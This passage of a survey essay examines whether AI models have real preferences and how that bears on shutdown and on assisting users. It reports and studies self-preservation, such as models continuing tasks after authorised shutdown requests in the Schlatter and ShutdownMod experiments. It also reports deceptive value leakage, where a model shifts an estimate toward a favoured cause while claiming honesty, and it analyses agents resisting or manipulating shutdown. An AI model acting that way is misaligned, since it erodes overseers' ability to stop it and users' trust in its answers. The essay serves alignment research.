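| "World-class" against "skilled" in the description of the model's role | 61.2% |
| Funding for a harmful cause against no sponsor | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the work. The 95% confidence interval was 48.7% to 53.6%, which rules out a large average effect, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The exhortation improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models were able to do better and the judges were able to detect it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate models in other settings.

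One reply is that an agent can prefer an outcome without working harder for it. A translator who would rather see prize money go to a cat shelter than a dog shelter will probably translate equally well for both. She may always do her best, or the preference may be too slight to affect her work. Fitted utilities are a poor guide to how much an outcome matters, because they measure differences relative to the noise in the choices. Someone who always buys the cheaper of two identical tins chooses very consistently, though the difference may be only a penny. In three of the four areas, both outcomes also involved saving lives, and a model might think either one worth its full effort.

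The effect of the exhortation doesn't fully answer this reply. It shows that the models weren't already doing their best, but an exhortation gives instruction as well as motivation. Among other changes, it made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer reports. The models may have understood that the user wanted something more thorough. The result for harmful causes is more relevant because it involved changing the consequence of winning. Models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. So consequences can affect the quality of the work, though training against helping with harmful projects would also explain the worse work.

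The reply therefore partly succeeds, because the experiment doesn't show that the models lack preferences between the outcomes. But functionalists expect a preference both to help evaluate options and to motivate action, and Zhou and Ackerman found only the first. For interpretationists, the utilities explain a narrower range of behaviour than their accuracy on held-out choices might suggest. A preference can be determinate within that range and still have no influence outside it.

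### Advice, refusals and reading tests

Other behaviour follows measured preferences more closely. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five leading models to compare, in pairs, 72 entities that could receive donations. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* reports that rankings from these choices closely matched those the models gave directly. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The rank correlation between preferences and advice was 0.94 to 0.98.

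However, a model could use the same judgement about which charities are best to answer both "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinion.

Refusals are less closely related to the original question. All five models declined more often to give advice about entities they preferred less, with rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Their preferences could be causing this, but training may also have made the models wary of controversial organisations, which would lower both the organisations' ranking and the chance of an answer about them. The models' stated reasons offer some support for the second explanation. Three models cited neutrality in 27–30% of their refusals about the least preferred quarter of entities, but in only 1–2% of those about the most preferred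 quarter.

When Slama and colleagues tested performance instead, the pattern mostly disappeared. They told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. On multi-step tasks involving tools, preferences made no detectable difference. This agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's result, although the two teams used different models and tasks.

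### When preferences leak into answers

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' values can influence their answers even when the user wants an unbiased one. In one task, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user adds that, because of a bet, a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate is on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause will receive one if it is on the other. Swapping the sides showed that the donation affected most models' estimates. In one run where the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and worked down to 36 million, repeatedly stating that the answer was honest, according to a summary of its reasoning. Qwen models often stated openly that they were aiming to benefit the good cause.

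Claude models also gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which develops Claude, than in OpenAI. Betley and colleagues partly infer the models' values from results like these, so the results can't also be independent evidence that a preference measured elsewhere carries over. The researchers don't assume that models pursue these values in every context.

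The leisure-activity task provides that independent evidence. Betley and colleagues first asked models which activities they preferred. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often chose the activity they had said they preferred. The bias remained when the models had a clock they could have used to choose randomly. A pick that looks arbitrary may therefore follow a preference, so researchers should be careful about treating split choices as evidence of indifference or a gap.

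These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. In the giraffe task, the model can change where the money goes just by choosing a different defensible estimate. In the writing competition, it would have to produce better work, which would only raise its chance of winning. Preferences may have more influence when an answer directly produces the preferred outcome and the task allows several answers. An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues also suggests this. Models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, and completing the task directly produced the outcome. A better test would keep the task the same and vary only how directly the model's work affects the result.

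### Stated principles and particular choices

A model's general statements may also not match its choices in specific cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and several concrete scenarios for each. They phrased each general question ten ways to measure how often a model endorsed a principle, then measured how often its choices in the scenarios followed that principle.

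The average gap between the two rates was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, a model that endorsed a principle in 90% of paraphrases but followed it in 53% of scenarios would have a gap of 0.37. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 1, meaning it always stated one principle and always acted on the other.

Some of the general questions, however, test something different from their scenarios. One asks whether people in general care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while its scenarios tell the model that it is Peter or Kate and ask which of two people it likes. A model can consistently believe that most people care more about looks and play a character who doesn't. Another general question is about sacrificing one person to save five, but in one of its scenarios a car would hit two people instead of one. A model that changes its answer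 when two people would be sacrificed can still hold that five lives outweigh one.

The study is better evidence that models' general statements predict their particular choices poorly than that models have no settled preferences. A model that always endorses caution in general but always takes one particular gamble is consistent in each setting, so its general statement and its choice may both be determinate. The mismatch still matters to anyone trying to predict what a model will do by asking about its principles.

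### A signal that tracks preferred tasks

Evidence from inside a model can help show whether an internal state plays the role of a preference. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Oscar Gilg, Pierre Beckmann, Daniel Paleka and Patrick Butlin looked for such a state in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model pairs of tasks, let it choose which to complete, and fitted a utility to each task. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests.

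They then showed the model one task at a time and recorded its internal activity, x, at the end of the request. Using 4,000 of the tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict the fitted utility:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the model's activity, and the further the activity lies along it, the higher the predicted utility. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It stayed above 0.8 when the new tasks came from a topic that was not in the probe's training data.

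A probe like this might only detect kinds of task that the model likes, such as mathematics. To test this, Gilg and colleagues changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rose or fell with the model's choices (a correlation of about 0.95). The probe also tracked choices when a task involved opposing preferences, such as a mathematics problem about cheese after the prompt had told the model that it loved cheese and disliked mathematics.

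In a stronger test, the researchers gave Gemma an "evil" persona. With the default assistant persona, the probe scored replies to harmless requests higher than replies to harmful ones by 4.52 points on average. With the evil persona, replies to harmful requests scored higher by 1.15. A comparison probe trained on another model's representation of the text did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain it. On Qwen, and on Gemma when the researchers took the reading at the end of the user's request, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

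To test whether this direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma's activity along it as the model read one task and against it as the model read the other. With a push equal to 6% of the activity's average size, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they reversed the push. Pushing along a random direction had no effect. The same method moved how often six other personas chose the favoured task from about 5% to 95% on average, and it could make the evil persona choose a harmless task.

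This is much stronger evidence of a preference than a correlation alone. It also weakens Goldstein's claim that nothing like desire comes between a language model's representations and its outputs, at least for Gemma's choices between tasks. But the direction may represent something broader than preference. Steering along it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, which suggests it also affects general willingness to do a task. Steering produced no comparable swing in Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from only one model.

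The results also bear on whether the network or the persona has the preferences. The evil persona's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's, at −0.15, but the assistant's probe predicted them with a positive correlation of 0.24. That correlation is weak, but it suggests that the personas represent their preferences in partly the same way. The preferences themselves differ, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a common set behind all the personas. They suggest that personas are likelier than models to have lives that can go well or badly, since this seems to require broadly consistent preferences. Not every persona shares these representations, however. When they fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, probes trained on one version could predict essentially nothing about the other.

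The probe gives every task an exact number, so it will rank any two tasks even if nothing in the model settles which it prefers. Its ranking alone therefore can't show that a preference is determinate. But Gilg and colleagues found that several independent directions track preferences on tasks like those used in training. These directions could serve as a set of functions like the set that describes Mara. If all the directions that influence choice rank one task above another, that would support a determinate preference. If they rank a close pair differently, and still do so after a slight improvement to either task, the preference may be unsettled inside the model as well as in its answers.

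## Whether agents that lack some preferences would accept shutdown

Some AI safety researchers want to give agents preference gaps so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The hard part is combining safety with competence, since an agent that did nothing would never interfere with the button.

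### Why an agent that prefers to stay on interferes

An AI agent whose job is to discover facts might think there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button if it leaves the button alone. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the chance to 10%, or try to cause the press, which raises it to 90%. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, it tries to prevent the press, because that raises the chance of that outcome from 50% to 90%. If it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown, it tries to cause the press.

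Thornley proves that this holds for every agent that meets six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. |
| Transitivity | If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z. |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one. |
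| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two outcomes that the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it. |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its present options. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent cares about what follows from interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself. |

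This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown. But if the agent's preferences are also complete, it will rarely lack a preference. Suppose the fact-finding agent could have a short or a long run, and could discover anything from 0 to 5 facts in either. It prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, then, as in the sweetening test, it must prefer a long run with 4 facts to the short run with 3. Each short run can therefore be tied with at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs.

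Thornley argues that having to give something up to interfere with shutdown would not reliably deter an agent, because a useful agent must be patient enough to give up something now for more later. For example, it might prefer finding 3 facts today and 8 tomorrow to finding 4 today and 5 tomorrow. If it also prefers 4 today and 5 tomorrow to 4 today followed by shutdown, then by transitivity it prefers 3 today and 8 tomorrow to 4 today followed by shutdown. It would therefore give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more.

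### Does the theorem apply to real agents?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not dispute the proof, but argues that it gives little reason to expect a catastrophe. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk, yet drops it when told to. An AI agent might similarly prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down once someone has asked. If it cares about people's wishes, it is not indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so it fails the condition about button manipulation. Even an agent that meets this condition could treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would end badly. (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown in a related way, as part of assisting a person whose preferences the AI does not fully know.)

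Thornley answers that developers could not be confident that they had trained a general and strong enough aversion to interference, partly because interference is a complicated idea. For example, an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user. Thorstad replies that an agent that doesn't always do what people want can still care enough to heed an emphatic warning of disaster.

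Thorstad is right that we can't use the theorem to predict how real agents will behave unless we know that they meet its conditions. But Thornley also uses the theorem to list conditions that a designer might try to make an agent violate. Thorstad's obedient agent violates the condition about interference, but only if training has given it roughly the right attitude towards people. Thornley proposes designing agents that violate completeness instead, as a safeguard in case that training fails.

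### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

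Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition does not distinguish a preferential gap from indifference or noise, so Thornley needs sweetening (slightly improving one option) to establish that the agent has a gap.

Mara's gap between law and music closes if one career offers a large enough raise. A shutdown agent with a gap like that would prefer to stay on whenever its plans were ambitious enough, which is when resistance would be most dangerous. The agent must therefore still lack a preference however much either trajectory improves. Thornley sees no reason why a gap should have a maximum size, although familiar human examples don't include gaps this wide.

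### Choosing when shutdown is uncertain

It might seem that such an agent would choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Thornley argues that it would reliably allow it, for the following reasons:

1. Whatever a competent agent does, it gives some probability to shutdown at each possible time. If it ruled out a time completely, no later evidence could change its mind.
2. The agent has no preference between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times. (Extending this from trajectories to lotteries takes three further conditions, which Thornley expects competent agents to meet.)
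3. An agent with no preference between some outcomes will not pay to make one of them likelier. Someone with no preference among ice-cream flavours would not bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one.
4. The agent will therefore not pay to make shutdown at one time likelier than at another.

Thornley calls this conclusion Neutrality. A badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips illustrates its effect. Resisting shutdown uses up resources that would have made one paperclip, but it makes the agent much more likely to run for longer.

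| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average number of paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip in both cases.

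This reasoning applies only if resisting requires the agent to give something up. Thornley expects that it almost always will, but discusses some exceptions. The agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Or it might see surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its power, and so expect to make many more paperclips if it resists and survives. Thornley thinks an agent that reasons this way would put very little effort into resisting, since surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of its power.

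Neutrality does not settle cases where an option does better for one shutdown time and worse for another. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, on which the agent adds up the utilities for each shutdown time and ignores how its choice affects the chances of those times. For example, an agent that earns money for its user could take $1 now or invest for $3 later. Taking the money yields $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a total of $2. Investing yields nothing if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late, for a total of $3. The agent therefore invests, so a neutral agent can still make long-term plans.

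The same rule can make the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it stays on. It has a 99% chance of staying on if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. The agent steals because theft brings in $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late, even though the expected totals are about $100 for work and $3 for theft. Thornley replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That works only if the damage from its first reckless choice is reversible.

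Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he is jailed. The dodger is wrong to ignore how paying affects his chance of going to jail, because he prefers freedom. A neutral agent has no preference between early and late shutdown, so by its own standards it isn't making the same mistake. Thorstad's practical objection is stronger. Users often care whether an agent keeps running, and an agent that won't give up anything to keep running will sometimes serve them badly. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax.

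### Training an agent to choose lengths at random

Ordinary training rewards an agent for finding the best option and choosing it every time. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use a reward that falls when the agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. In their small grid-shaped worlds, an agent collects coins before shutdown and can press a button that gives it more time. It plays a series of rounds in the same world, and its reward for a coin is

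r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it has chosen, i is the round number, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m ensures that the best long trajectory earns no more than the best short one. The other factor rewards the agent for choosing the length it has chosen less often. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and in four rounds the agent has chosen the long trajectory three times and the short one once. In the fifth round, its reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long trajectory again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random. Over the 32 rounds that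 Cullen and colleagues used, an agent that always chose the same length would earn a little under half as much as one that chose each length with equal probability.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) had reported success with simple agents trained in a single grid world. Cullen and colleagues tested whether neural networks could do the same in worlds they had not seen. They scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. They scored usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected given the length it chose. In the June 2026 write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The first group also scored higher for usefulness, at 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with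 0.67 and 0.64 for the agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choice kept the first group from memorising the training worlds.

The team also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written scenarios. In a typical one, the model is drafting a policy memo and can keep its default shutdown time or request a longer run. On new tasks, Qwen's average probability of choosing the longer run fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost always chose the better result available for the run length they picked.

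The researchers then tested whether the models would give up points to influence their shutdown, which they had not been directly trained on. In one scenario, a speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, with a 40% chance of late shutdown. The model can raise that chance to 70% by giving up one point whether shutdown comes early or late. This increases the average score from 6.0 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse.

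| Model | Average probability of paying | Share of scenarios where paying was the likelier choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0% |

The training clearly moved both models in the intended direction but did not make them neutral. A neutral agent never accepts a lower score to influence when it is shut down, so a model that does this with a probability of 0.3 lacks the required preference by Thornley's own definition. Sampling at a temperature near zero would almost eliminate this behaviour, but it would also eliminate the random choice between lengths. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score in every case, so it may have learned to avoid changing the shutdown time rather than to ignore it.

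These results also came from multiple-choice answers about imagined shutdowns. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions showed that preferences that appear in such answers may have little effect on what a model does elsewhere. The team has not yet tested whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense, which includes choosing to run longer when the job requires it.

### Would the agent complete its own preferences?

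Even if training leaves a gap in an agent's preferences, a capable agent might have reason to close it. The threat of a money pump need not be such a reason because, as Thornley points out, the agent can avoid a money pump by making a plan and sticking to it, as Mara does.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that completing its preferences can benefit such an agent, which is a different point from avoiding losses. An example shows how this could apply to Thornley's agent. Suppose it will face one of two choices, each with a 50% chance:

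- a short trajectory with 10 paperclips, or a long one with 1;
- a short trajectory with 1 paperclip, or a long one with 10.

If it chooses at random in both cases, its short and long trajectories both contain 5.5 paperclips on average. If it plans to take the 10 paperclips whichever choice comes up, short and long trajectories are still equally likely, but each contains 10. Neutrality therefore gives the agent reason to adopt the plan. But an agent that follows this plan reliably chooses a long trajectory over a short one when the long one is productive enough, so by Thornley's definition it has preferences between trajectories of different lengths.

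Also in 2023, Sami Petersen answered the worry about exploitation with a formal rule for choosing whole plans. The agent adopts a plan that no other available plan beats by the agent's own standards, and keeps to it. This protects it from money pumps without requiring complete preferences. When the agent knows which choices are coming, many plans may be unbeaten, so the gaps in its preferences can remain. The rule is less reassuring when chance decides which choice the agent will face. In the paperclip example, it forbids choosing at random, because another plan beats doing so. Thornley also reports an unpublished derivation of Neutrality by Petersen, from the principle that an agent should prefer a lottery that is better within every group of outcomes it can compare. That principle also favours the plan that beats choosing at random.

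Thornley discusses a closely related problem called managing the news. An agent is about to learn whether its prospects are good or bad. Before it finds out, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the agent's prospects are good. In Thornley's example, building the robot raises the agent's expected earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 if shutdown is late and leaves them at $2 if shutdown is early, so a neutral agent would build it. If the agent waited for the good news before deciding, the agent would not pay to resist shutdown.

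Thornley considers this unlikely to be a serious problem, because an agent can do it only by binding itself or a helper in advance, which uses up resources. But this deters the agent only if it uses up enough of them. If one dollar counts equally whenever shutdown comes, the robot in the example is worth building if it costs less than about 42 cents. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore strongest for agents that can make reliable commitments using few resources, and software agents may be able to do this more easily than people.

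### If the preference is vague instead of missing

Thornley's argument assumes that the agent definitely lacks a preference between early and late shutdown. Neither Thornley nor Williams discusses an agent for which this is indeterminate, but combining their accounts suggests that such an agent would be less safe.

Suppose the paperclip agent's attitude to running for longer has two sharpenings. On the first, it cares only about the number of paperclips, so resisting shutdown is worth 1.8 and allowing it is worth 1.2. On the second, it also dislikes running for longer, which takes 3 off the value of any long trajectory, so resisting is worth −0.9 and allowing shutdown is worth 0.9. The agent has a preference about shutdown on both sharpenings, so the principle that agents won't accept a loss to shift probability between outcomes they have no preference between never applies. Caprice permits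 the agent to resist, because resisting is best on one sharpening. On Rinard's theory, it is indeterminate whether the agent may resist.

A gap alone does not remove this danger. Mara could have a true gap between law and music, and Caprice would still permit her to pay a little to make music likelier, because the payment is worthwhile on the utility functions that favour music. Thornley's agent is safe because it also refuses to pay for such shifts. Thornley notes that neutral agents violate the independence axiom. Dubra and colleagues' theorem assumes that axiom, so its sets of utility functions cannot represent these agents.

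The vague agent's first decision could also have lasting effects. On Williams's mind-making account, an agent that happens to resist shutdown rules out the sharpening on which resisting was wrong. It then determinately prefers to stay on and will resist the next attempt too. Merely keeping a record of its choices would make it behave the same way. Allowing shutdown could settle its preference the other way, but an agent that does so may never run again, so most agents still running after several shutdown attempts would be ones that had settled on resisting. This effect depends on agents carrying their records forward, so it is more of a concern for agents with lasting memory than for a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh.

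Training an agent to choose lengths at random would not show whether it is neutral or has vague preferences, since an agent following Williams's rule for vague preferences also chooses at random. Sweetening would not help either, because gaps and vagueness both persist after it. A more informative test is to offer the agent influence over its shutdown in exchange for something it values. A neutral agent always refuses, while one with vague preferences sometimes accepts. The fine-tuned language models still sometimes accepted, which vagueness or incomplete training would explain equally well.

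### How current agents respond to shutdown requests

Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further problems 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply, so much of it may have come from unclear instructions.

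In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) removed another ambiguity, whether the request is genuine. They took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and asked a model to continue. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check the request's digital signature before deciding. The tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Seven models, 150 tasks, six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording made 63,000 tests.

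Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. In 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model confirmed that the request was authorised but carried on anyway. The stated reasons for continuing included that the task came first or was nearly finished.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without giving the agents any way to verify the request. In another test, they hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read. The right response in that test was to keep working.

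| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a hidden, unauthorised request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

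All the figures in the table are for Terminal-Bench. Fable 5's rate of failing to stop fell from 23% to zero when it could check signatures, so a model that fails to stop may doubt that the person asking has the authority, rather than prefer to keep running.

Compliance is just as hard to interpret. A model that stops might have a complete ranking with obedience at the top, or might prefer shutdown. It might prefer to stay on but expect resistance to fail, or it might be following a habit from training that has little to do with its preferences about shutdown. It might also have recognised that it was being tested. Two other language models judged the benchmark transcripts very likely to be evaluations, with average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1, though they were less sure about the SWE-chat transcripts. A model with a vague preference could also comply on one occasion and resist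 on the next.

Even a perfectly neutral agent might fail these tests. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the moment when the agent receives a particular signal. Neutrality then keeps the agent from giving anything up to change when the signal arrives, but obeying the signal is a separate requirement. In ShutdownMod, the request has already arrived, and a model can resist just by carrying on with its task, which may require no sacrifice. Conversely, Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would count as fully compliant.

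A test of preference structure would have to vary what the agent gains by staying on. ShutdownMod does this to some extent by sending requests at different points in the task. On SWE-bench, failures to comply rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, and models more often wrote that they had nearly finished. This is the pattern to expect from agents that prefer completing a task to stopping just short. On Terminal-Bench, however, failures peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% by the end, partly because models less often questioned whether the request was genuine. A cleaner experiment would keep the request and its position the same, change only the value of the unfinished work, and let the agent give something up to influence whether the request is sent.

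## Acting for people whose preferences are unsettled

An AI assistant that books trips or answers email has to act on someone else's preferences. Suppose the law firm wants Mara's answer tonight, and she has left the reply to her assistant. She may have already decided on music without saying so, in which case her preference is settled but the assistant doesn't know it. Or nothing about her may settle whether she prefers law or music, and then there is no preference for the assistant to discover, however well it knows her.

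### What a question can find out

If Mara's weight on income is 0.4, law scores 6.4 and music 7.4. If it is 0.6, law scores 7.6 and music 6.6. Suppose she has one of these two weights and the assistant considers them equally likely. Accepting and declining the job are then both worth 7 on average. If the assistant asks her first, it gets her the better career either way, which is worth 7.5 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the bother to her amounts to less than 0.5 on the same scale.

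This calculation doesn't work if both weights are sharpenings of an unsettled preference, because Mara can't report a weight she doesn't have. She might say "law" if the question mentions the salary and "music" if it mentions the orchestra. If she says "law", she may start planning around it, and by the next day she may have a settled preference that the question helped create.

Asking again in different words gives the assistant some evidence about whether a person's preference is settled, since a settled preference should produce the same answer. The evidence is imperfect, because people may also repeat an answer just to be consistent.

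Software that asks clarifying questions is often designed as if the user already has a preference to uncover. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), one prompt gives a language model several candidate preference profiles with a probability for each, and another describes the user's "true profile" as an unknown subset of listed preferences. *Beyond expert users* (2026) criticises the assumption that users can answer any question, partly because it rewards agents for asking too many. GPT-5.2, for example, asked a median of nine questions. The paper's alternative model tracks which features the user has formed a preference about so far, and lets the conversation add more. But a target item fixed at the start determines what the user will prefer about each feature. The model therefore covers unformed preferences that could form in only one way,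 but not preferences like Mara's, which could form in several.

### Filling gaps with an unstated rule

An assistant should at least notice when the information it has doesn't settle a question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. They gave the models lists of preferences and asked four kinds of question:

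- Atomic questions concern one item, such as its position in someone's ranking.
- Comparative questions ask which of two items or bundles someone prefers.
- Aggregative questions ask how many people prefer one item to another.
- Structural questions ask for an arrangement that meets some condition, such as an allocation of houses that no group would want to trade away from. Sometimes no such arrangement exists, even though everyone's preferences are known.

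The clearest failures came from comparing bundles. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, sushi second, curry third and soup fourth. This ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have pizza and soup or sushi and curry, so the right answer is that one can't tell. On questions like this, with rankings of 50 items, every model chose the bundle containing the single best item at least 80% of the time, even when the other bundle was far larger, with up to about 20 items. When one bundle was better item by item, the models almost always answered correctly, so they understood the task.

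Favouring the best item is one reasonable way to extend the ranking, but the models presented it as the person's own preference. They stated it as an assumption in at most 17% of answers. When allowed to write code, they built the rule into the program, which made the problem harder to see, and they still got every such comparison wrong.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried several ways of prompting the models to recognise undetermined questions. The results for GPT-5.2 on bundles, with 30 questions of each type, show that this is difficult.

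| Prompt given to GPT-5.2 | Correct when the ranking settles the answer | Correct when it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hint | 100% | 0% |
| Multiple choice, including "not enough information" | 97% | 0% |
| General warning not to assume an answer | 43% | 80% |
| Warning about this specific kind of gap | 73% | 27% |
| Worked examples | 93% | 10% |

The explicit "not enough information" option helped much more on another task, in which the models had to work out from a long list of paired comparisons whether one item ranked above another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised at most 13% of the pairs whose order the list left open when it didn't have the option, but all four models recognised every such pair when they had it. Claude also began to choose the option for pairs whose order did follow from the list, and its accuracy on the hardest of those fell from 100% to 33%. Worked examples mostly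 helped only with the kind of gap they illustrated.

An assistant that says "I can't tell" too often is less harmful than one that invents preferences, but users will soon stop relying on it. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scoring was also strict for a practical assistant, which may have to order dinner even when it can't tell what the user prefers. It could still order the pizza and soup without claiming that the user prefers them.

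### Building a utility function from a description

Some systems ask a language model to estimate, from a person's description of what they want, how much that person would pay for various items. They then fit a utility function to the answers and use it to choose for the person. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) checked whether any single utility function could fit such answers.

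They wrote nine short descriptions of people looking for flights, apartments or hotels, and asked six models two types of question about them. The first type asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The second presented two items with prices and asked how much the second item's price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model's answers to the first type are $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and $500 for flight Y, which costs $350. Y is then worth $150 more than its price to the person, and X is worth $100 more, so Y's price would have to rise by $50 to make the person indifferent. If the model gives a different figure in response to the second type of question, its answers are inconsistent.

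The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. They then tested each description separately. For five of the six models, no utility function fitted the answers for any of the nine descriptions. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of only four descriptions, but the errors of its best fits were as large as other models', so its answers were probably noisier rather than more consistent. The best fit was typically off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

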